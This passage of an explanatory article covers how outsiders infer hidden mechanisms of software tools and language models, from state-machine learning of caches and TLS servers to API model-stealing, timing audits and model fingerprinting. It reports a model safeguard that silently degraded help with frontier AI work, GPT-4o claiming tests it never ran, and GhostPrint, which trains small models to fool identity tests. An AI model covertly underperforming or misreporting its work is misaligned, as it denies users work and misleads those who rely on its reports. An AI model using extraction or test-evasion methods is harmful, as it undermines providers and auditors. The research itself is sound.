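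An allowance of five extra states may be too small. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. If the hypothesis has eight states and the tester missed one flag in the tool, there may be eight extra states. With ten inputs, the tester would then have to try a billion input sequences from each state.

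According to the same paper, existing test sets also catch many machines with far more extra states than the tester allowed for, as long as every state of the tool lies within a few inputs of one that the hypothesis already covers. For much ordinary software, this seems more realistic than assuming a small total number of states. The tests still miss a mode that begins only after a long, specific sequence of inputs.

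### What a run of passes shows

An agent with a few dozen queries will try some inputs rather than a complete set of tests, and see whether any reply contradicts its hypothesis. If none does, the agent can calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the hypothesis fails.

Suppose the hypothesis is wrong for a fraction *p* of inputs, and the agent tests *N* inputs chosen at random. The probability that all *N* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For 60 tests, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. If all 60 pass, the agent can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hypothesis is wrong for less than about 5% of inputs. This upper limit on *p* is approximately 3/*N*, a formula known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

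For the agent that sent 40 queries to the search tool, the limit would be about 7%. That figure is valid only if the agent drew the queries at random from the searches it wants to make a claim about. It probably picked them itself, and several were near-copies of each other, so the 7% does not strictly apply. If it deliberately chose hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary use may well be lower, though this does not follow from the formula.

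The limit also does not apply to kinds of input the agent did not sample, such as endgames if it tried Hallinan and colleagues' chess tool only on openings.

A failure can also be too rare for random tests to find. For example, a search tool might run different code whenever a query begins with one particular four-letter string. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter strings. If an agent sends 1,000 queries that each begin with four random letters, the chance that at least one triggers the different code is 1 − (1 − 1/456,976)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The agent would need about 317,000 queries for an even chance.

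The 95% limit still holds in this case, because 1,000 passes put the failure rate below 0.3% and the true rate is about 0.0002%. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to use the tool, but the agent has missed a whole branch of the code, which matters to someone who wants to know how the tool is built.

Trying random letters is a poor way to find a string that a person chose. An agent that tries `test`, `demo` and a few other likely words might find the branch in ten queries. It would succeed because it knew which words programmers tend to use, so the method would probably fail against someone who wanted to hide the branch.

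### Learning how a processor manages its cache

Researchers have identified some hidden mechanisms of real systems from the outside. In *CacheQuery*, Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues (2019) worked out rules that Intel processors use to manage their caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each part of it has a few slots, called lines. When they are full, a rule called the replacement policy determines which block of data to remove.

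The software loads blocks in a chosen order and times each load, since a block still in the cache loads faster. To find which block the policy removes from a four-line cache, it loads A, B, C and D, then a new block X, and checks whether A is still there. It repeats the whole sequence to check B, C and D in turn. An L*-style learner combines the answers into a state machine, using conformance tests in place of equivalence queries.

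On three Intel processors, the researchers learned these policies:

| Where | States | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First-level caches of all three, and one second-level cache | 128 | PLRU, a known policy |
| Second-level caches of the other two | 160 | Previously undocumented |
| Selected parts of the third-level caches of the same two | 175 | Previously undocumented |

Identifying the 128-state policy took more than 50,000 queries. A machine with 128 states is small by software standards, but an agent that has called a tool a few dozen times has made only about a thousandth as many queries.

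The guarantee is conditional, as Moore's theorem requires. If the policy is deterministic, either the learned machine behaves exactly like the true policy, or the true policy has over *k* more states than the learned machine, where *k* is the test depth the researchers set. In their trials on simulated caches, *k* was 1. They disabled hardware features that might influence the real policy, so they may have learned a restricted version of it.

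The researchers already knew that the system was a cache, how many lines it had, and that a replacement policy depends on which line the processor uses and not on what the line contains. They built this knowledge into the software, so the learner never had to discover how a cache stores data, and they describe this step as key to making the method work. Even so, learning time rose steeply with the number of lines. Learning PLRU from a simulated cache took 1.5 seconds with eight lines (128 states) and more than 34 hours with 16 lines (32,768 states).

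Vila and colleagues then tried to turn the state machines into readable rules. They wrote a program template in which each line has an age, and a solver searched for rules that matched the learned machine. For the 175-state policy, the solver took 26 hours and found rules that can be stated in four sentences. A new block gets age 1. When the processor uses a line, its age becomes 0 if it was 1, and otherwise becomes 1. The policy removes the leftmost block with age 3. If no line has age 3, all the ages go up by one until one does.

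This is one program with the right behaviour, and it may not describe the actual architecture. The researchers note that the solver can find different programs if it starts from a different random seed. The template also had no way to express PLRU, which keeps its information in a tree, so the solver found no rules for the one policy that engineers already knew well.

Vila and colleagues also describe a less demanding approach by Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke, who sent random sequences to the hardware and compared the results with about 300 simulated caches. This approach can't guarantee a correct answer, because the real policy might not be among the 300, but it was fast and accurate in practice. Having a finite list of candidates makes the problem much smaller. If each query could rule out half of the remaining designs, nine queries would be enough to identify one out of 300.

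### Learning how TLS and TCP programs handle messages

Network protocols are another success. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides exchange messages in a set order. Several organisations have written their own programs to handle it. De Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), tested nine of these programs as black boxes with a version of L* and the W-method. They learned the server side of each with eight types of message and a command that reset the server, and this took between 9 minutes and more than 8 hours per program. Their figures for three versions show where the effort went:

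| Program | States | Time (h:mm) | Membership queries | Queries to check hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 0:45 | 1,370 | 5,613 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 0:09 | 456 | 1,347 |
| mbed TLS 1.3.10 | 8 | 0:39 | 520 | 2,939 |

In these three cases, 75% to 85% of the queries were used to check hypotheses. The share would have been higher if the researchers had not known that a closed connection stays closed. This let them skip tests that continued after the connection closed, which cut the number of checking queries more than fifteenfold for the GnuTLS 3.3.12 server.

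The older GnuTLS version had more states than the protocol needs. If a client sent a "heartbeat" message (normally a way to check that a connection is alive) during the handshake, the server moved to a parallel set of states, where the handshake seemed to continue normally but failed at the end. The black-box tests showed all of this, but the reason came from the source code. The program collected the handshake messages in a buffer for a final check, and the heartbeat emptied the buffer. The tests could not have shown that the program had a buffer, though a good engineer might have guessed it.

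All nine programs produced different state machines. De Ruiter and Poll suggest that a tester could use the differences to identify which program a remote server is running. The identification would rest on outputs alone, but it requires a list of known programs to compare with and could go wrong if the server runs something that is not on the list.

The method also "[w]ill not find carefully hidden backdoors", as de Ruiter acknowledges in the slides for his talk, *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*. A backdoor that opens after a long secret sequence of messages works like a combination lock, because a tester has to send the whole sequence correctly to open it.

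TCP, the protocol that delivers data reliably between computers, was harder to learn because its messages contain large numbers. *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations* (2016) puts the practical limit for learning algorithms at around 100 different inputs. The researchers therefore wrote a translator between a few abstract messages and real packets. They also allowed only one connection at a time and at most one byte of data per packet.

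The researchers' packet-capturing software sometimes missed a reply, which made the same test appear to give different results, so they repeated each observation three times. Linux occasionally merged packets, and they could learn a model of it only by leaving out the `send` command. The models still revealed several places where the Linux, Windows and FreeBSD programs violated the written standard. But the researchers say explicitly that a model that fits every observation so far may not fit the next one.

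### What a hosted tool lacks

Many of the tools an agent calls, such as a commercial search service that runs on the vendor's own machines, do not meet the conditions under which these projects succeeded.

| Condition | Caches and protocols | Hosted search service |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Researchers could return the system to a fixed starting state | A new session may clear the agent's history, but not the index, stored results or usage limits |
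| Repeatable outputs | The same sequence gave the same result, after some work to remove noise | Results may vary because of random choices, experiments on users or updates |
| Few inputs | Eight TLS messages; nine inputs for an eight-line cache | Any text |
| Bounded class of designs | A deterministic machine with a limited number of states | Possibly a database, several models and other companies' services |

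Without a reset, the agent cannot fill in an observation table, because the tool must start from the same state for every cell. Vila and colleagues had to find reset sequences by hand for some caches. They could tell a sequence was wrong when the same inputs gave different results. On a hosted service, the agent would not know whether such a difference came from a bad reset, a random choice or another customer's activity.

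Randomness makes each observation more expensive. If a tool returns a certain page first on some attempts but not others, the agent has to estimate a frequency. To get it within five percentage points with 95% confidence can take about 385 repetitions of a single query. At that rate, the 15 sequences that were enough for the small allowance tool would become more than 5,700. Randomness may also stop the learning altogether. Vila and colleagues could not learn the third-level cache of one processor, partly because a section of it behaved non-deterministically. (The processor also lacked a feature that they used elsewhere to make the cache smaller.)

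A hosted tool can change while the agent is testing it. At one query per second, the 50,000 queries for the 128-state policy would take about 14 hours. A search company might update its index several times during those hours, and the agent would then combine replies from different versions of the service into one model.

An agent can reduce the number of inputs it has to test by grouping them, as the TCP researchers did. It might treat all product codes as one input and all common nouns as another, and test one example of each. But the agent is then assuming that the tool handles every member of a group the same way. If the tool treated one four-letter prefix differently, the agent would miss this unless it happened to pick an example with that prefix.

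Seeing some of a tool's internal state would help a good deal. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* presents StateInspector, which monitors a running protocol program's memory as well as its inputs and outputs. Its developers report that it finds deeper states and learns more efficiently than earlier methods. It does not need the source code, but it must run alongside the program, which the customer of a hosted service normally cannot arrange.

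If part of a hosted tool meets the conditions, an agent may still be able to learn that part. For example, a flight-booking service might change how it ranks flights every day but handle `hold`, `pay` and `cancel` by fixed rules, and offer a test account that the agent can reset. With only three inputs and a handful of states to test, the agent could use a few hundred queries to build a well-supported model of the order in which the service accepts those calls. The model would not cover how the service ranks flights.

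## What do timing, probabilities and other traces reveal about the inside?

Learning a tool's behaviour one reply at a time is slow, and most hosted tools don't meet the conditions it requires. But an investigator can sometimes measure part of a tool's design more directly, from the traces it leaves in the probabilities the tool returns, its response time or the style of its text. Security researchers call a trace a side channel when it comes through something other than the intended output, such as response time. The best results so far concern language models that companies offer over the internet, which are tools themselves and are often built into other tools.

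### The width of a language model

A language model reads a prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token is to come next. The model computes the logits from its hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers that holds the result of its earlier computation. The model's hidden dimension, or width, is *d*, and it is one of the main design choices. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

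The last step is a multiplication:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *z* is the list of logits, and *W* is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. *W* is the same for every prompt. In LLaMA 7B, *d* is 4,096, so the model's 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with four tokens and *d* = 2 shows how this becomes visible from outside. Suppose its weights give these logits:

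*z*₁ = *h*₁, *z*₂ = *h*₂, *z*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *z*₄ = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

| Prompt | Hidden state (invisible to the observer) | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | *z*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

An observer who sees only the logits can notice that row C is row B minus row A. Any further prompt will also give a row that is a combination of A and B. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows one can pick so that none is a combination of the other picked rows. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the observer adds, but it could reach four if the four logits could vary freely.

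The same holds for any *d*. If the hidden states for many prompts form the columns of a matrix *H*, the table of logits is *Q* = *WH*, and its rank is at most *d*. The rank equals *d* if both *W* and *H* have rank *d*, which is nearly always true with more than *d* varied prompts. An observer can therefore find *d* by adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

Computers round numbers, so in practice the rows never cancel exactly. Researchers calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and look for the point where those values drop to the level of rounding error. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of them.

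The exception was GPT-2 Small. The width in its configuration file is 768, but the measurement gave 757. The researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions, so the measurement matched its actual computation.

The reading can also be too high. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence in which the provider adds extra columns to *W* and feeds them random noise, and they used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out that, even without such a defence, the rank overstates how many dimensions the content has if the model passes its information through a narrow nonlinear layer shortly before the end.

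Different programs can still return the same outputs, so the rank gives the width only under the researchers' assumption that the last step has the standard form *z* = *Wh*. Carlini and colleagues could recover *W* only up to an unknown invertible matrix *G*, because the weights *WG* with the hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* produce the same logits. Kalman found the same freedom in linear systems. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the layers below.

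### The 2024 results and what providers changed

Commercial services did not return full lists of logits in 2024, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. These services also let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full lists by combining these two features. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

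| Model | Width | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered all of *W*, up to the unknown *G*, for ada and babbage, at a cost of $4 and $12. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published it the same year in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

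This is about as good as outside inference gets, because the researchers gave an exact number for an internal property of a secret system and the owner confirmed it. But it took millions of queries and two features that most callers never use, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return the log-probability only of the token the model produced, and no longer accept a logit bias.

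### NightVision

Ellis and colleagues asked how much of a model's architecture an outsider can still infer under these restrictions. Their method, NightVision, estimates the model's width, depth (the number of layers) and total number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

NightVision estimates the width using the rank argument, but with much poorer data. It can use log-probabilities in place of logits because they differ only by scaling and by one constant per prompt, which changes the rank by at most one. Each call returns only one token and its log-probability, but the calculation needs values for the same tokens across every prompt. NightVision therefore samples each prompt repeatedly until enough tokens have appeared for enough of the prompts. It uses unusual prompts for which the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens, so that many different tokens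 appear. For a model with a width of 4,096, the table needs at least 4,096 prompts and 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million cells.

For the depth, the researchers use response times. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, every token exchanges information with other tokens, so for long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. They model the response time *T* for a prompt of ℓ tokens as:

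*T* ≈ β*L*ℓ²*d* + α

*L* is the number of layers. The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software, and the researchers estimate them from open models whose width and depth they know. They can then solve for *L* using an estimate of the width, *d*. Any error in *d* carries over to *L*, so if the estimated width is a fifth too low, the depth comes out a quarter too high.

The parameter count *P* then follows from the other two numbers. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, which the researchers use as a default, their formula is roughly:

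*P* ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²

*V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 128,000 tokens, this gives 8.0 billion, which is correct for that model. The multiplier of 13 would be different for a model with other proportions.

NightVision estimated the width of 32 open models, ranging from 135 million to 30 billion parameters, with a mean error of 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the mean errors for depth and parameter count were up to about 53%. For smaller models, these errors were often over 100%.

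The 53% figure applies only if the investigator already has an accurate width. When the researchers used NightVision's width estimate instead, the average errors on their larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

With an error of 53%, the estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters would be about 3.8 or 12.2 billion. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to identify the model.

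Some of NightVision's accuracy comes from knowledge of how engineers design models. It rounds its estimate of the width to a multiple of 128, because designers almost always choose such numbers. The rounding probably helped with some of the exact results. It also ruled out an exact result for the narrowest model in the set, because that model's width, 576, is not a multiple of 128.

The researchers needed more than 200 billion tokens per target for models with billions of parameters, with a median of about 400 billion. To reach an error of 30% or less on the width, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. An agent that makes 40 calls of 1,000 tokens each uses 40,000 tokens, which is one five-millionth of 200 billion. The timing stage needs only 10 million tokens, but that is still 250 times the agent's total.

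The agent would also need to know that its target is a standard transformer. NightVision does not test this, and the formula would return a number of layers even from the response times of a keyword index. Even among transformers, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the rest. The researchers tested the method only on transformers that they ran themselves. A commercial service adds network delays, other customers' traffic and hardware that the investigator cannot see.

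### What a faster reply gives away

Response times give more reliable answers, but to narrower questions. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether language model providers cache prompts. A service that does so keeps its intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same words, so the later reply starts sooner.

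Gu and colleagues collected two sets of 250 response times from each service. One set came from prompts that repeated all, or the first 95%, of an earlier prompt, and the other from fresh strings of random letters. If a service has no cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than once in 100 million audits.

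In September and October 2024, researchers detected prompt caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers, so one customer could in principle learn that another had recently sent a prompt with a certain beginning. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the researchers told them about the findings.

OpenAI had not said what architecture it used for text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model of the kind that search tools use. Such models are usually one of two types of transformer: an encoder, which computes its internal result for each token from the whole text, or a decoder-only model, which uses only that token and the ones before it.

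The audit found that the service replied faster to a text that shared its first 95% with an earlier one. The embeddings of the two texts differed, so the service must have reused its work on the shared beginning rather than returned a stored answer. An encoder cannot do this, because a new ending changes its results for every earlier token. Gu and colleagues therefore concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer.

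The argument for that claim about components is strong because there were two main candidate architectures, and computer scientists know exactly which of them can reuse computation from the start of an earlier input. No published ground truth was available to check the claim, but the audit did well where there was some. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, it found that colleagues in one organisation shared a cache and that separate organisations did not, which matches the providers' documentation.

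Finding no timing difference is much weaker evidence than finding one. DeepSeek documents its cache, and its replies include the number of tokens read from the cache. Gu and colleagues used those counts to confirm that they were hitting the cache but found no significant difference in response times, so timing alone would not have revealed it.

The audit used prompts of 5,000 tokens. In further trials, the researchers could not tell cached prompts from new ones when the prompts were very short, as most search queries are. The largest tests used about 34 million tokens and cost $1.69 to $8.44 on the chat services. At those prices, the 200 billion tokens for NightVision would cost $10,000 to $50,000.

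When Gu and colleagues sent the same text repeatedly, the embeddings in the fast replies also differed from those in most of the normal ones, by about 0.0001 or less in each number. The researchers suggest that the cache stores the numbers at lower precision. Some of the slowest replies differed from both, perhaps because they came from a different type of processor. Both guesses are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them.

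The agent with the shop's search tool could learn a little from timing. If a repeated query is consistently faster, something probably cached the result. The cache could be in the tool, in another company's service behind it, or somewhere on the network in between. A reranker would be harder to detect. It adds work for each page on its shortlist, but the tool may fix the shortlist's length, and then the agent couldn't vary it to see whether the delay changes.

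### Estimating size from obscure facts

Other methods need only the text of a model's answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model cannot work out the year a little-known organisation was founded the way it can work out the answer to an arithmetic question. It has to have stored the year, which takes parameters.

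Li measures this in bits. If an organisation could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possible answers, so picking one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512). The test has 1,400 questions, chosen so that other knowledge helps little. For example, it excludes AI researchers, because a model could guess their field from the conferences where they publish. It also excludes people and organisations whose names are easily confused with others.

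The number of facts a model can reproduce rises roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Li fits this relationship to open models of known size, then uses it to estimate a closed model's size from its score on factual questions.

Because the score rises with the logarithm of model size, the size estimate is sensitive to small errors in the score. Suppose that a model with ten times as many parameters scores 20 percentage points higher. A score that is 3 points too high would then inflate the estimated size by a factor of 10^(3/20), or about 1.4. Training data could easily cause such an error, since a model that saw more text about obscure organisations would look bigger than it is. A model with access to a search engine could look bigger still. The test measures stored knowledge, so using it to estimate parameters assumes that the closed model learned its facts about as efficiently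 as the open ones.

Still, 1,400 short questions are far more practical than 200 billion tokens. An agent could put them to a chat service in an afternoon, but not if it were limited to a few dozen calls.

### Picking a model from a list

Many services, such as customer-support bots, run on an undisclosed language model. Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify the model by comparing the service's answers with those of known models. De Ruiter and Poll suggested identifying TLS programs in the same way.

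Identity is the last and strongest of the claims set out earlier, but with a list of candidates it can be easier to establish than a description of the components. Choosing one model out of 27 takes less than 5 bits of information. The investigator can run all 27 on the same questions and see which answers match, without any theory of how a model's inside produces its style. If the match is an open model such as Llama 3 8B, its width, depth and parameter count are in the published files. With an unknown design, the investigator has no list to choose from, nothing to run for comparison and no file to look up.

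Fingerprinting is still far from certain. Developers usually give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which can change its answers a great deal. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue in *AdaptPrint* that earlier methods do poorly because they send every service the same fixed questions, whatever its system prompt, and expect recognisable answers. A medical assistant, for example, may refuse a question about code.

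AdaptPrint sends the service questions suited to it and compares the replies with candidate models' answers to the same questions. It also checks how well each candidate matches the service when continuing one of those replies or answering a follow-up question. In an initial test of the idea behind this method, each of four small models generally assigned its highest probabilities to its own text.

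The researchers tested AdaptPrint on 27 candidate models under 18 system prompts:

| The right model was among | AdaptPrint | Best earlier method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first choice | 80.6% | 48.1% | 3.7% |
| The top three | 90.3% | 69.0% | 11.1% |
| The top five | 92.1% | 76.9% | 18.5% |

The first choice was wrong about one time in five, even though the correct model was always on the list. In practice, a service may use a model the investigator has not listed. Li, Zhang and Meng report that AdaptPrint also performs well when it is allowed to answer "none of these". They assume the service does not change its model during the test.

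Fingerprinting also needs text that the model wrote. The shop's search tool returns product pages that people wrote, so its replies would contain very little of an embedding model's or reranker's "style", even if the tool used both.

### When the provider wants to fool the test

A provider has a financial motive to defeat fingerprinting, because it could charge for a strong model and run a cheap one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) presents GhostPrint, a method that trains a small model to pass as a larger one by imitating its answers to the kinds of question used in fingerprinting tests. The training takes little compute. The researchers tried the method against three published tests.

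| Model that the customer receives | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unchanged | 12.0% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 2B, tuned to pass as 7B | 95.0% | 58.5% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 7B itself | 92.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, tuned to pass as 7B | 76.0% | 71.3% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, tuned to pass as Medium | 80.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% |

The percentages show how often each test accepted the model as the larger one. LLMmap accepted the tuned Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B slightly more often than it accepted the real Gemma 7B. Tuning left the smaller model's general ability almost unchanged. It scored 38.1% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, compared with 37.9% before tuning and 58.7% for the 7B model.

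Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares whole distributions of answers, was the hardest test to cheat. But it accepted an unchanged Phi-3 Mini as Phi-3 Medium 43.3% of the time, so a pass was weak evidence of a model's identity even when no one was cheating.

Imitating a model from another family was harder, at least on LLMmap. A Gemma 2B tuned to imitate Qwen2 7B never passed that test, and a Qwen2 1.5B tuned to imitate Gemma 7B passed it 6% of the time. Both passed LLM-idiosyncrasies more than 95% of the time. A customer who ran both tests would have caught nearly all of these fakes.

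Zhang and colleagues also use a rank argument to explain why the fakes work. They compare one weight matrix from each model, where the large model's matrix has a higher rank than the small one's. An adjustment that takes little compute adds a low-rank matrix to the small model's. If that doesn't close the gap in rank, some inputs must give different results, so unlimited testing would expose the small model. But customers pay for every query, and published tests concentrate on a few kinds of question, so the adjusted model only has to match the large one on those.

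The study assumes that the cheating provider knows how the test works and what sort of questions it contains, which makes cheating somewhat easier. The largest model the researchers imitated has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the biggest commercial models. But they do weaken any identification based on style alone. A match with Gemma 7B shows only that the service behaves like Gemma 7B on the test questions.

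### Which Claude answered?

Even a provider that isn't trying to deceive testers can leave them unsure which model answered. This happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and flagged prompts went to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, without reaching Fable 5.

How easily testers could tell which model had answered depended on how they used the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and didn't mention this in the answer text, but recorded the switch in a separate log event. Testers who searched the logs could sort the answers correctly. Most testers instead used the programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced an open refusal. Opus 4.8 would answer these prompts only if the caller asked for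 it, which in June meant naming the fallback model in the request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. According to a later version of Anthropic's documentation, each response has a field naming the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another.

The testers identified the model by reading records that Anthropic supplied. The answers would have been poor evidence. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it ran as the chosen model. If the two rates can be compared directly, Fable 5 is only about 1.4 times as likely as Opus 4.8 to pass a task, so one pass does very little to identify the model.

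Users who don't check the records can miss the switch. Kilo, a company that sells a coding agent, measured its own use of Fable 5 and found that Opus had handled 861 of 5,408 steps, or about one in six. In 53 sessions, Opus had handled every step. Kilo notes that its tasks resemble those that trigger the classifiers, so its rate is probably higher than most users would see.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that left no record for the user. When it detected work on developing frontier language models, it made the model less effective at that work. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's testing and safeguards, put the affected share of traffic at about 0.03% (roughly one request in 3,300), from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A tester who sent a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably never have triggered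 it.

The system card also revealed the safeguard to the public. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

An agent is often one step further from the model than these testers were. If a tool uses Claude, the tool's developer receives the field that names the model, and the agent sees that name only if the developer passes it on. The name would then be documentation, as reliable as whoever supplied it. A provider passing off a small model as a large one could put the large model's name in that field.

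## How well do AI agents infer hidden mechanisms in experiments?

If researchers build a hidden mechanism themselves, they can measure how well an agent infers it because they know the right answer. Several groups have done this since 2025. Their mechanisms are much simpler than a commercial search service, but the experiments show how agents investigate and where they go wrong.

The results depend on whether researchers score how often the agent predicts the right output for inputs it has not tried, or how well its description of the mechanism matches the real one.

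Suppose a black box doubles any number it receives. One agent says the box adds the number to itself, and another says it shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left. Both can get full marks for predicting outputs, but at most one has described the code. Conversely, an agent may describe the rule correctly but make an arithmetic mistake when it predicts an output.

### Lists, strings and shopping baskets

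Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested GPT-4o on three types of black box:

- Programs: 100 short programs that take a list of whole numbers. One returns the third number in the list. The model can submit any list and see the output.
- Formal languages: 46 rules for building strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The model can submit a string and learn whether the rule allows it.
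- Equations: a formula from economics that gives each basket of goods a utility, *U* = (*a*₁*x*₁ʳ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙʳ)^(1/*r*), where the *x*s are quantities. The model can submit two baskets and learn which has the higher utility. It knows the formula but not the weights *a* or the exponent *r*.

All three have description scores. For programs and languages, GPT-4o wrote out the rule, and another version of GPT-4o scored it from 0 to 10 against the true rule. For equations, the researchers measured how far the model's weights and exponent were from the true values.

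Half the points for each program depended on describing it in the simplest way. This scoring rule suits hidden programs with at most 12 operations better than it would suit real software.

For comparison, the researchers ran Bayesian inference on the same data. This method starts with a probability for each possible rule, *P*(*H*), and updates it as the data *D* come in:

*P*(*H* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *H*) *P*(*H*)

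A rule gains probability if it makes the observed data likely. The true rule was always among the method's candidate rules, which gave it a big advantage over any investigator of a real tool.

When the examples were chosen at random, GPT-4o at first did better than Bayesian inference on programs and languages, perhaps because it already knew what such rules tend to look like. But its scores peaked at about 10 examples, even when it was given up to 100, while Bayesian inference kept improving.

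GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. It began with 10 random examples, made up to 50 queries, and generally scored higher with more queries. In one case, the hidden language consisted of strings with equal numbers of As and Bs followed by twice as many Cs as As. GPT-4o's first rule allowed the numbers of As and Bs to vary independently. It corrected the rule after the box rejected several of its test strings, including ABCCCC. It then tried ABCC, which the box accepted.

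To test whether the improvement came from better data or from the process of choosing queries, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same queries and replies as ready-made data. It scored lower on all three types of box than when it had made the queries itself. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries.

Geng and colleagues conclude that choosing queries helps a model because it can test and revise its own beliefs. That seems plausible, but some of the gap may come from extra reasoning, since GPT-4o wrote out its analysis as it chose queries and the version given ready-made data did not have those notes. When GPT-4o chose queries without writing any analysis, it scored 43.4 out of 100 on programs and 24.1 on languages. With analysis, it scored 50.8 and 34.7, which are still low scores for such small mechanisms.

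### Rules that contradict their own data

Two human experts read 20 failed answers for each type of box, all from the trials with random examples. They attributed 17 of the 20 program failures to overcomplication, where the model reads too much into the data and proposes an unnecessarily complex rule. They attributed 16 of the 20 equation failures to overlooking, where the model doesn't make proper use of the data. The language failures were more mixed, with 8 cases of overcomplication, 11 of overlooking and one of neither.

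GPT-4o overcomplicated its description of one hidden program. The program returned the third number in the list, but GPT-4o wrote that it sorts the list in ascending order and then returns the third number.

| Input | Actual output | Output under GPT-4o's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 | 5 | 51 |
| 61, 45, 74, 27, 64 | 74 | 61 |
| 36, 17, 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 23, 4, 78, 84 | 78 | 78 |

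The two rules happen to agree on some lists, but GPT-4o's answer contradicts the first example in its data. The extra step made the description wrong as well as too complicated.

In one case of overlooking, the true weights for four goods were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with an exponent of 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5. The first comparison in its data is again enough to show the mistake. GPT-4o's formula gives the two baskets utilities of about 46 and 53, but the first basket actually won, by 36.6 to 36.2 under the true formula. GPT-4o claimed that it had analysed the data and tested various combinations, but its answer contains no such tests.

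The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, seemed able to keep learning from random examples but did not score significantly higher overall. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the other models are from about the same time, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The types of mistake may be more lasting, and later studies found similar ones.

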